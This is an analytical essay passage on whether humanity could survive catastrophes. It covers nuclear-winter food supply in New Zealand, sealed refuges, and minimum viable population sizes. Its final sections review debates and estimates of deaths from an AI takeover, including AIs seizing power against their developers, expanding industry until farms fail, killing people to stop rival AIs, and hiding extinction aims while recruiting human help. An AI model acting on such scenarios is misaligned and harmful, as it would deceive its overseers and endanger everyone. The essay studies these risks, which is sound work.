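Milk spoils within days unless tankers collect it and factories process it. The tankers run on diesel, and New Zealand has imported all its refined fuel since its only oil refinery closed in 2022. It also imports tyres, lubricating oil, valves, electronics and many chemicals, and often flies in foreign experts to repair essential machinery. Crops could replace some of the milk, but *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* found that the country's current output of frost-resistant crops couldn't feed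 all its people after a nuclear war.

A rough calculation suggests that fuel for farming would be a smaller problem than fuel for everything else. Growing grain with machines takes about 100 litres of diesel per hectare. If each hectare fed 18 people, feeding New Zealand's 5.3 million people would take about 300,000 hectares and 30 million litres, less than 1% of the diesel the country uses in a year. Since 2025, the law has required fuel companies to hold about three weeks' supply. If yields fell by 58%, as they do in the model, that stock could cover about three harvests, provided the government reserved nearly all of it for farms. Farmers would also have to plough up pasture, and tractors would eventually break down for lack of parts.

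King and Jones reached a more hopeful conclusion partly by assuming that New Zealand could keep some of its electricity grid running with parts made at home, and that its farmers could manage without imported fertilizer and machinery. The country gets most of its electricity from rivers, underground heat and wind, so the first assumption is reasonable for a few years. It is harder to defend for several decades, because the country makes few of the parts.

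Refugees could use up the surplus food in Australia and New Zealand. In Boyd and Wilson's figures for 150 Tg of soot, Indonesia could not feed about 44 million of its people, and the Philippines could not feed about 61 million. That is 105 million people in total, while Australia and New Zealand together could feed only 89 million extra. Few refugees could reach New Zealand without large ships, because it is about 2,000 kilometres from Australia and much farther from Asia, but Australia would be easier to reach.

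The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that New Zealand would probably get through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions. Boyd and Wilson think it might instead end up with an economy like that of the eighteenth century. This disagreement matters little for extinction, because around 100,000 Māori lived in New Zealand in 1769 without metal tools, cattle or wheat. Even without industry, the country could support far more people than the species needs to continue.

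### Sealed refuges

A bunker protects its occupants from conditions on the surface only if it doesn't depend on the surface for supplies. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) calls this surface independence. Breathable air would run out first, and the buildup of carbon dioxide would disable people before the lack of oxygen did. A person breathes in about 0.6 cubic metres of oxygen a day and breathes out a little less carbon dioxide. In a sealed room with 100 cubic metres of air per person, about the size of a small flat, carbon dioxide would reach 3% after six days, while oxygen would still be at 17%. After eleven days oxygen would fall to 14%, but carbon dioxide would be at 6%, which is enough to cause confusion and severe breathlessness.

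Chemical filters can remove the carbon dioxide, and electricity can split water to make oxygen. With enough power, the next limits are heat and food. Growing one person's food under lamps takes roughly 5 kilowatts of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. Growing food for a hundred people would take about 500 kilowatts, and an underground refuge would overheat unless it could get rid of that heat. Baum and colleagues suggest piping the heat into surrounding rock or groundwater, or building the refuge inside a glacier. They also suggest making food chemically. Protein from gas-fed bacteria takes only about a tenth as much energy as growing food under lamps, although the refuge would need a supply of gas.

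Storing food is much simpler if the disaster will end. A hundred people eating only grain would need about 220 tonnes for ten years. That much grain would fit in a room 10 metres square and 3 metres high, and would cost about $50,000 at $230 a tonne. They would need oil, beans and vitamins too, but these wouldn't change the order of magnitude. This wouldn't work for a disaster lasting a century, because even well-sealed grain keeps for only a few decades.

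Biosphere 2 is the best-known attempt to avoid this limit by growing food and recycling air. It cost about $200 million to build and had about 2,000 square metres of farmland, several small wild habitats and electricity from outside. Its eight residents entered in September 1991 and stayed for two years. Oxygen ran short because of the facility's design. Soil microbes used up oxygen, and the concrete walls absorbed much of the carbon dioxide they gave off, so the plants couldn't turn it back into oxygen. The residents' breathing alone would have taken around seven years to use up as much oxygen, even without any plants to replace it.

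The crew also went hungry. During the first six months they ate about 1,780 kilocalories a day, and the men's average weight fell from 74 to 62 kilograms. The ecologists Joel Cohen and David Tilman reported in 1996 that 19 of the 25 vertebrate species had died out, along with every pollinating insect, while ants and cockroaches multiplied. The crew split into two hostile groups of four. Biosphere 2 was an early design, and a refuge with less soil and more effective filters would do better. But even with constant power and doctors nearby, the eight people needed outside help within sixteen months, and nobody has yet shown that a sealed refuge could support people for generations.

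Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, argue that nuclear submarines would make cheap refuges, since they can supply power, oxygen and fresh water for years and can survive nearby nuclear explosions. Food limits how long they can stay at sea. A missile submarine carries about 150 people, and patrols usually last two to three months, although recent British ones have lasted about 200 days. Turchin and Green think a submarine might be able to produce food, but none does now. Crews are also mostly men, so a single crew would be poorly suited to starting a new population.

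Polar stations have a similar weakness. About a thousand people spend the winter in Antarctica, far from any likely target, but they live on food and fuel that ships and aircraft bring each summer. They could ration their stores for perhaps a year or two, and then they would have to fish, hunt seals and penguins, or leave.

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, is sceptical that building more refuges would help much. Many catastrophes would either kill too few people for a refuge to matter or do so much damage that its occupants would die too. Submarines, government shelters and isolated peoples already provide some protection. Beckstead thinks the main benefits of purpose-built refuges would be isolation and a group of people who could work together. This is a good argument against spending heavily on bunkers, but it doesn't support the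 no-refuge premise. If people already live in many places that could serve as refuges, a disruption has to reach all of them to cause extinction.

### Why small populations die out

Most people carry a few faulty gene variants that do no harm as long as they inherit a working copy from their other parent. Relatives often carry the same faulty variant, so their children are more likely to inherit it from both sides. The children of first cousins have two identical copies of about one-sixteenth of their genes, and about 4 percentage points more of them die before adulthood than of other children. In a small population, everyone eventually becomes related. If N people in each generation have children, and they choose partners at random, the share of the original genetic diversity left after t generations is about

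(1 − 1/(2N))^t

After ten generations, or about 250 years, a group of 10 would keep 60% of its original genetic diversity (heterozygosity), a group of 50 would keep 90% and a group of 500 would keep 99%. People in the group of 50 would then be slightly more inbred than the children of first cousins.

This loss slows quickly if the population grows. If 50 people doubled their numbers every generation, they would lose only about 2% of their genetic diversity in total. Fifty survivors with enough land and food to raise large families would therefore face much less genetic danger than 50 in a bunker with no room for more.

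Chance can destroy a small group much faster than inbreeding can. The formula for escaped microbes, (d/b)ⁿ, also works roughly for people. If births outnumber deaths by 5%, a group of ten has a 61% chance of dying out and a group of a hundred has less than a 1% chance. But the formula treats deaths as independent, and accidents and epidemics kill many people together. In 1885 fifteen men from the South Atlantic island of Tristan da Cunha, most of its adult men, drowned when one boat was lost.

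### How many people are enough

Estimates of the minimum viable population range from about a hundred people to tens of thousands, largely because researchers ask different questions. The geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980 that 50 breeding individuals would avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and that 500 would keep enough genetic diversity to adapt over the long term. Later researchers argued for doubling both numbers. These figures are for an idealised breeding population. A real group includes children and old people and has unequal family sizes, so it would have to be perhaps three times as large.

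Studies that include bad years and accidents give larger numbers. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007) combined estimates for 212 species, mostly wild animals, and found a median of about 4,200 individuals for a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations. Estimates for long space voyages vary even more. Marin and Beluffi (2018) calculated that 98 people could sustain a crew for 6,300 years if strict rules decided who had children with whom. The anthropologist Cameron Smith (2014) recommended at least 14,000 people for a voyage of only 150 years, because he allowed for disasters and wanted the travellers to stay healthy. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people.

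Real founder populations suggest that the low estimates can be enough, at least when people can spread into empty land. Genetic studies suggest that about 70 to 190 women were among the founders of the Māori population, which grew to around 100,000 within five centuries. Rodriguez notes that the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Several inherited diseases are more common among them as a result, but their numbers grew rapidly.

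An even smaller group, of fewer than 30 HMS *Bounty* mutineers and Polynesians in total, settled Pitcairn Island in the Pacific in 1790. By 1800 murder, accident and illness had killed all but one of the fifteen men, but the population still reached 193 by 1856.

These examples are biased because populations that died out left no descendants to study. The mutineers found stone tools and carvings on Pitcairn, left by Polynesians who had lived there for centuries and then disappeared. Archaeologists think people on Pitcairn and nearby Henderson Island depended on trade with a larger island and could not sustain themselves after it stopped. The Norse settlements in Greenland, with perhaps 2,000 people, also vanished after more than four centuries. Both populations were large enough to persist, or nearly so, by the genetic estimates, but they disappeared because their surroundings changed or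 their contact with other people ended.

Hu and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that the ancestors of modern humans fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for 117,000 years. If so, a population of a few thousand survived for more than 4,000 generations, though it lost much of its genetic diversity.

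Other geneticists doubt that this happened. Hu's team found the signal clearly in African populations but not in non-African ones, and other methods don't detect it in similar data. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2025) argued that it was probably a statistical artefact. The finding would be encouraging if it were true, but the case that a few hundred people can be enough doesn't depend on it.

### Losing almost everyone

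Rodriguez considered catastrophes that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, and estimated the chance that extinction would follow within about a generation. She thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely even in the last case, which would leave about 800,000 survivors with damaged infrastructure and a cold climate.

Survivors could live at first on what the dead left behind. If 800,000 people shared the world's remaining supplies, even the scarcest would last at least 50 years in theory, though many supplies would spoil within about a decade. Meanwhile, people could learn to farm and fish from books and one another. Rodriguez acknowledges that European explorers often starved in places where local people lived well, because they lacked local knowledge. But more than a billion people today are subsistence farmers and already know how to grow their food. If the survivors were scattered in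 bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. They could do this within a generation unless fear of disease or violence kept them apart.

The main argument is that many separate groups are unlikely to all die out. If each of k groups dies out with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that they all die out is pᵏ. Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that they all die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damage to the climate. She spent between one and ten hours on each part of the analysis and calls it a first step, so the exact numbers deserve little confidence, though the argument that it is hard to kill every group is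 stronger.

The argument depends heavily on independence, as Rodriguez says. Suppose there is also a chance c that something kills every group together. The probability of extinction is then

c + (1 − c) × pᵏ

If c is 10%, the chance that every group dies can't fall below 10%, however many groups there are. Droughts, fires and local wars rarely strike everywhere, so c is probably small for the catastrophes that Rodriguez considers. It would be much larger for an industry that changed the whole atmosphere or kept taking land until none was left.

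The length of the disruption matters as much. If 800 groups each had a 50% chance of dying out in a decade, about 400 would remain at the end of it, and the survivors could found new groups once conditions improved. If conditions stayed as bad for a century and nobody founded new groups, the expected number left would be 800 × 0.5¹⁰, or less than one. Rodriguez assumes that any cooling would last a decade at most, and she leaves out a second catastrophe. Neither simplification would hold if an industrial disruption continued.

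### What a refuge could outlast

The table sets the disruptions considered so far against an island that can feed itself and a shelter stocked for ten years.

| Disruption | Island that can feed itself | Shelter stocked for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Soot that clears within about a decade | Could last, with a poorer economy | Could last if farming is possible afterwards |
| Loss of infrastructure, climate unchanged | Could last without modern industry | Little use, since farms outside still work |
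| Climate that becomes much colder or hotter and then settles | Could last if some land stays farmable | Could help people through the worst transition |
| Organism that kills crops or people | Could last only if the organism doesn't arrive | Useless if the organism is still outside when people leave |
| Industry that keeps expanding | Could last only until the industry or its effects arrive | Could last until the stores run out |

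A slow change would also remove some of an island's advantage. The sea protects Tasmania and New Zealand from sudden cooling, but in a permanent haze the sea would eventually cool too. People would still have places to live. At the depth of the last ice age, foragers lived on every continent except Antarctica and perhaps the Americas, and a stable climate like that would leave large areas fit for farming.

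Escaped organisms are the hardest case to judge. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018), Turchin and Green expect islands to protect well against many biological risks but warn that birds could carry disease to them. Closed borders would do little against a microbe that could grow in seawater or soil and travel on the wind, as mirror bacteria might. People in a sealed refuge could avoid infection only while the seal held, and they would need filters, medicines and clean seed for as long as the organism survived outside.

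No existing refuge could outlast an industry that never stopped growing. If industry took farmland first, it could starve most people about five doublings before it covered the whole planet. An island left until last would therefore survive about five years longer than the main farming regions if industry doubled every year, and about 115 years longer if it grew by 3% a year. Heat or pollution could shorten that time. People on the island would survive beyond it only if the expansion stopped, or if whoever controlled it spared the island or maintained a shelter for some people.

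## Whether an AI-run expansion would go that far, and whether it would stop

Solar panels would cover about half the world's cropland once industry's energy use had doubled three times, and without food trade that would be enough to starve most people. The early-damage premise also assumes that AI systems in charge of industry would keep expanding it after harvests failed. Nobody has observed anything like this, so the evidence consists of arguments about what goals such systems would have and what they would lose by holding back.

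### Why indifference would be enough

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that doesn't care about people and can reach its goals better with more resources. Such an AI could harm people without having a reason to, because by assumption it has no reason to leave alone the things they need to live.

Soares argues that an AI could make Earth freeze by enclosing the Sun to collect its light, even if it mined asteroids instead of Earth, which is a tiny part of the solar system. An indifferent AI would also use Earth as well as the Sun, as long as living things yielded more energy than collecting them used. From memory, he puts the energy in a square metre of biosphere at about ten times the sunlight that falls on a square metre in a day.

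Land plants hold around 450 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release about 16,000 exajoules, or 110 megajoules per square metre of land. Sunlight at the ground averages 16 megajoules per square metre a day, so this is about a week's worth. It is also about 27 years of today's energy supply. An industry that used eight times as much energy as today would burn it in a little over three years, and one that used a thousand times as much would burn it in ten days. The fuel in forests would therefore be worth collecting early in an expansion but hardly worth it later. Burning forests is a much better example of early damage than enclosing the Sun, because an industry able to enclose the Sun would have passed every threshold at which farming fails long before.

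Soares also expects people to lose their usefulness as workers and trading partners, as horses did when cars arrived. Horses survive largely because some people like them. An AI that liked people would keep people alive too, but he thinks that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as giving it exactly the goals its makers intend. He adds that an AI might kill people to stop them from building a rival, though those deaths would be deliberate and not a side effect. In the comments, he acknowledged that the post covers only a completely indifferent AI, and that the case for everyone dying also needs an argument that AI wouldn't care about people at all.

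### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares's post that an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was more like 50% than 99%. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. He thought the main drawback of sparing people would be delay, since developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down by something more like a month than a year. He also thought it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industry would ruin the climate than that people would die because an AI had enclosed the Sun.

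A month's delay would lose an AI so little because it could eventually use the resources of other galaxies, which drift out of reach over billions of years. A year's delay would lose roughly one part in several billion of them. Christiano argued that with so little to lose, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would decide the outcome. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on protecting nature and honouring gods.

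Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, replies to people who think a superintelligence would spare the Earth because the solar system is so big. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to anyone who asks. This is a good answer to people who argue only that sparing the Earth would take few resources. But Christiano's argument also requires the AI to care a little, and people do often give small sums to things they care about a little.

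The real disagreement is about whether AIs would care about people. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024) reprints a related exchange between Christiano and Soares. Christiano argues that humans, the only intelligent species we can observe, would spend more than a millionth of their resources on the wishes of weaker creatures. He thinks AIs might end up similar because they learn by imitating people and under pressure to seem kind. Soares replies that most ways of caring about weaker creatures would not leave people alive and recognisable, though during the exchange he moved slightly towards thinking that an AI might keep people and reshape them. One example of a kind species is a reason not to put the chance that AIs would care near zero, but it can hardly show whether that chance is 10% or 80%.

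The tiny shares in this debate are shares of what an AI would eventually own, but harvests would fail long before it owned much. At eight times today's energy use, an industry would have about 150 terawatts. A billionth of that is 150 kilowatts, enough to make protein from natural gas for about 250 people, so an AI that set aside only that share would let nearly everyone starve. A billionth wouldn't cover everyone's calories until energy use had doubled about 28 times from today's level. To save everyone at the earlier stage, the AI would have to give up 3 or 4% of its supply. That would matter very little to an AI that planned over billions of years, but an impatient one might refuse.

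Christiano thinks pure indifference is a less likely cause of mass death than several others. AIs at war might be unable to risk even a few days' delay to spare humans, a weak AI might kill people to win or keep control, and some AIs might want the Earth in particular or be in a great hurry.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expects about half of all living people to die if AIs acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. He puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and his numbers are guesses not based on data or a model.

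His definitions are unusual. Death includes changing people drastically without their consent, and extinction means that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years.

| Cause | Deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if industry hasn't caused extinction | 5%, on the same condition |
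| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

The extinction figures combine to a probability of a little under 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the average death toll to around half of all people.

His estimate for industry starts from the view that fully indifferent AIs with all the power would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of expansion. He then works out how likely it is that something would restrain them:

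1. There is an 85% chance that AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive.
2. There is a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, or about 70%, in which people are spared.
3. There is a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which cuts the 20% to about 15% and raises the result to 72%.
4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which adds a little more and leaves roughly a 25% chance that industry kills a high fraction of people.

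A slight motive to spare humans might not be enough if the AIs were impatient or racing each other. They might also never get round to it, just as large organisations often neglect minor tasks.

The 85% depends heavily on trade. Greenblatt thinks other beings, including aliens an AI meets later, might pay it to keep people alive. He also counts acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts the other will reciprocate. Nobody has any evidence that these trading partners exist. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he attributes perhaps 60% of his optimism to trade and 40% to AIs caring about people for their own sake. He gives a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, without trade, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. Without trade, the chance of people being spared would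 be roughly 0.35 × 0.85 = 30%, and industry would kill a high fraction of people in about 70% of takeovers instead of 25%.

One commenter thought that an AI that cared slightly about people might still do nothing for them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, because they would always rather have another peach. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up a small amount of resources for people, even when those resources could go to something the AI valued more. He thinks most people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Both kinds of mind seem possible, and it isn't known which training would produce.

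In the same comments, Greenblatt raised his estimates for industrial expansion to about a 35% chance that it kills more than half of all people and a 25% chance that it causes something close to extinction. If his other figures stayed the same, the total chance of extinction would be about a third.

### Keeping people without keeping the Earth

Greenblatt also says that an AI with a slight motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in shelters. He thinks the AI could keep expanding until it could build the shelters, then pause while it moved people in. The pause would probably last less than a year, and perhaps less than a month. Sparing the Earth by doing more of the growth in space would probably delay the expansion by less than a year, and almost certainly by less than three. Storing digital copies of people's brains would take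 even fewer resources, but many people would regard that as death.

The loss of the world's farms alone therefore wouldn't determine how many people died. Growing food for 8.3 billion people under lamps, at about 5 kilowatts each, would take around 42 terawatts. That is more than twice today's energy supply but only about a quarter of what an industry eight times as large would have. Moving everyone within a month would be harder, since about 280 million people would have to move each day, some twenty times as many as now travel by air. This would take a much larger industry than today's, and the shelters would have to be ready before stored food ran out.

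The result would also depend on what the AI cared about. If it wanted each living person to survive, it would need shelters for billions, but if it only wanted the human species to continue, a shelter for ten thousand would be enough, and nearly everyone else could die.

### Would people let it happen?

John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, argued in a 2026 reply to Greenblatt that people would fight back if industry were destroying their surroundings, for example by boiling the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die as bystanders, the AI would have to disarm humanity almost instantly without killing people, and then not care that its industry killed them anyway.

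Levin therefore expects superintelligent AI to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He compares this to airliner crashes, most of which kill either nobody or everyone on board. He gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%, and 29% that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in captivity. These figures don't assume a takeover; if one happened, he would expect about 89% of people to die. He also doubts that a rogue AI would carefully weigh how many galaxies it would lose by sparing people, because today's systems often misbehave in erratic ways.

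The crash comparison works poorly for famine. In the nuclear winter study by Xia and colleagues, the share of people without food rises gradually with the amount of soot, because countries differ in climate and in how much food they grow. A disruption that stopped at a fixed size could easily kill a third of humanity. Levin's pattern is more plausible if the disruption keeps growing. One doubling of energy use would expand solar panels from half the world's cropland to nearly all of it, so the period when about half of people could be fed might be short.

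People would have the best chance of resisting early on, while the machines still needed them to mine, make repairs and generate electricity. But the early losses might not look like an emergency. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, farming ends one region at a time, and by the time people protest they have little money or power left.

### RAND's test of the opposite view

In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND published a study of whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. According to Vermeer in Scientific American, they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They didn't ask whether an AI would try, and they didn't count a collapse that left survivors.

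RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause, but couldn't rule it out. It judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors and that a pandemic was a plausible extinction threat, though isolated communities would be a major obstacle. None of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep operating after society collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) also reported that AI was currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

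This is good evidence that those three threats wouldn't kill everyone as a side effect. It is much weaker evidence against side-effect extinction in general, because the team didn't study an industry that kept growing. Vermeer says that killing everyone would take further action after society began to collapse, since some people would survive the first disaster. A growing industry could kill those survivors as a side effect when it reached their land and air.

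The Existential Risk Observatory criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), arguing that an AI could take control without killing many people. The Netherlands, for example, had 9 million inhabitants and surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once in control, the Observatory argued, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The argument about time is sound, but it applies only if the AI never loses control and either aims to kill people or keeps expanding.

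### A shock that passes and growth that continues

The no-refuge premise depends mostly on how long the disruption lasts. Suppose a refuge can feed itself as long as the disruption stays below some level L. After a shock, such as soot entering the stratosphere, the disruption starts at a higher level D and then fades. The refuge has to live on its stores for about

τ × ln(D / L)

years, where τ is the time the disruption takes to fall to 37% of its starting level. If the sky held 150 Tg of soot and the refuge could farm again at 16 Tg, it would need stores for about 6 years with the shorter published lifetime for soot (2.5 years) and 19 years with the longer one (8.7 years). Some refuges might manage that, and those that could fish or grow a little food would need less.

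If the disruption starts below L and keeps doubling every T years, the refuge is safe for

T × log₂(L / D)

years, and after that it never becomes safe again. A refuge that could tolerate ten times as much disruption would gain only 3.3 doublings. That is a little over three years if industry doubles every year, and about 78 years if it grows by 3% a year. Better preparation could carry people all the way through a shock, but against continuing growth it could only gain time for something else to stop the expansion.

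The number of survivors would depend on where the growth stopped. If industry halted after covering half the world's cropland, most people might already have starved, but the remaining half could feed the survivors many times over. If it halted after taking all the cropland, survivors would still have pasture, forest and the sea, at least if the climate stayed tolerable. Covering the whole planet would take about five more doublings after mass starvation. If, for illustration, the expansion had a 20% chance of stopping at each doubling, the chance of completing all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Greenblatt's original figures imply a 60% chance of extinction if industry kills a high fraction of people, which corresponds to about a 10% chance of stopping at each doubling.

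The expansion could stop if the AIs reached their goals or moved their growth into space, or if their machines failed once the people who understood them were gone. Greenblatt warns that even if most AIs lost interest, any that still wanted to expand would carry on unless the others prevented them. After most people had died, the survivors would have little power to stop the expansion.
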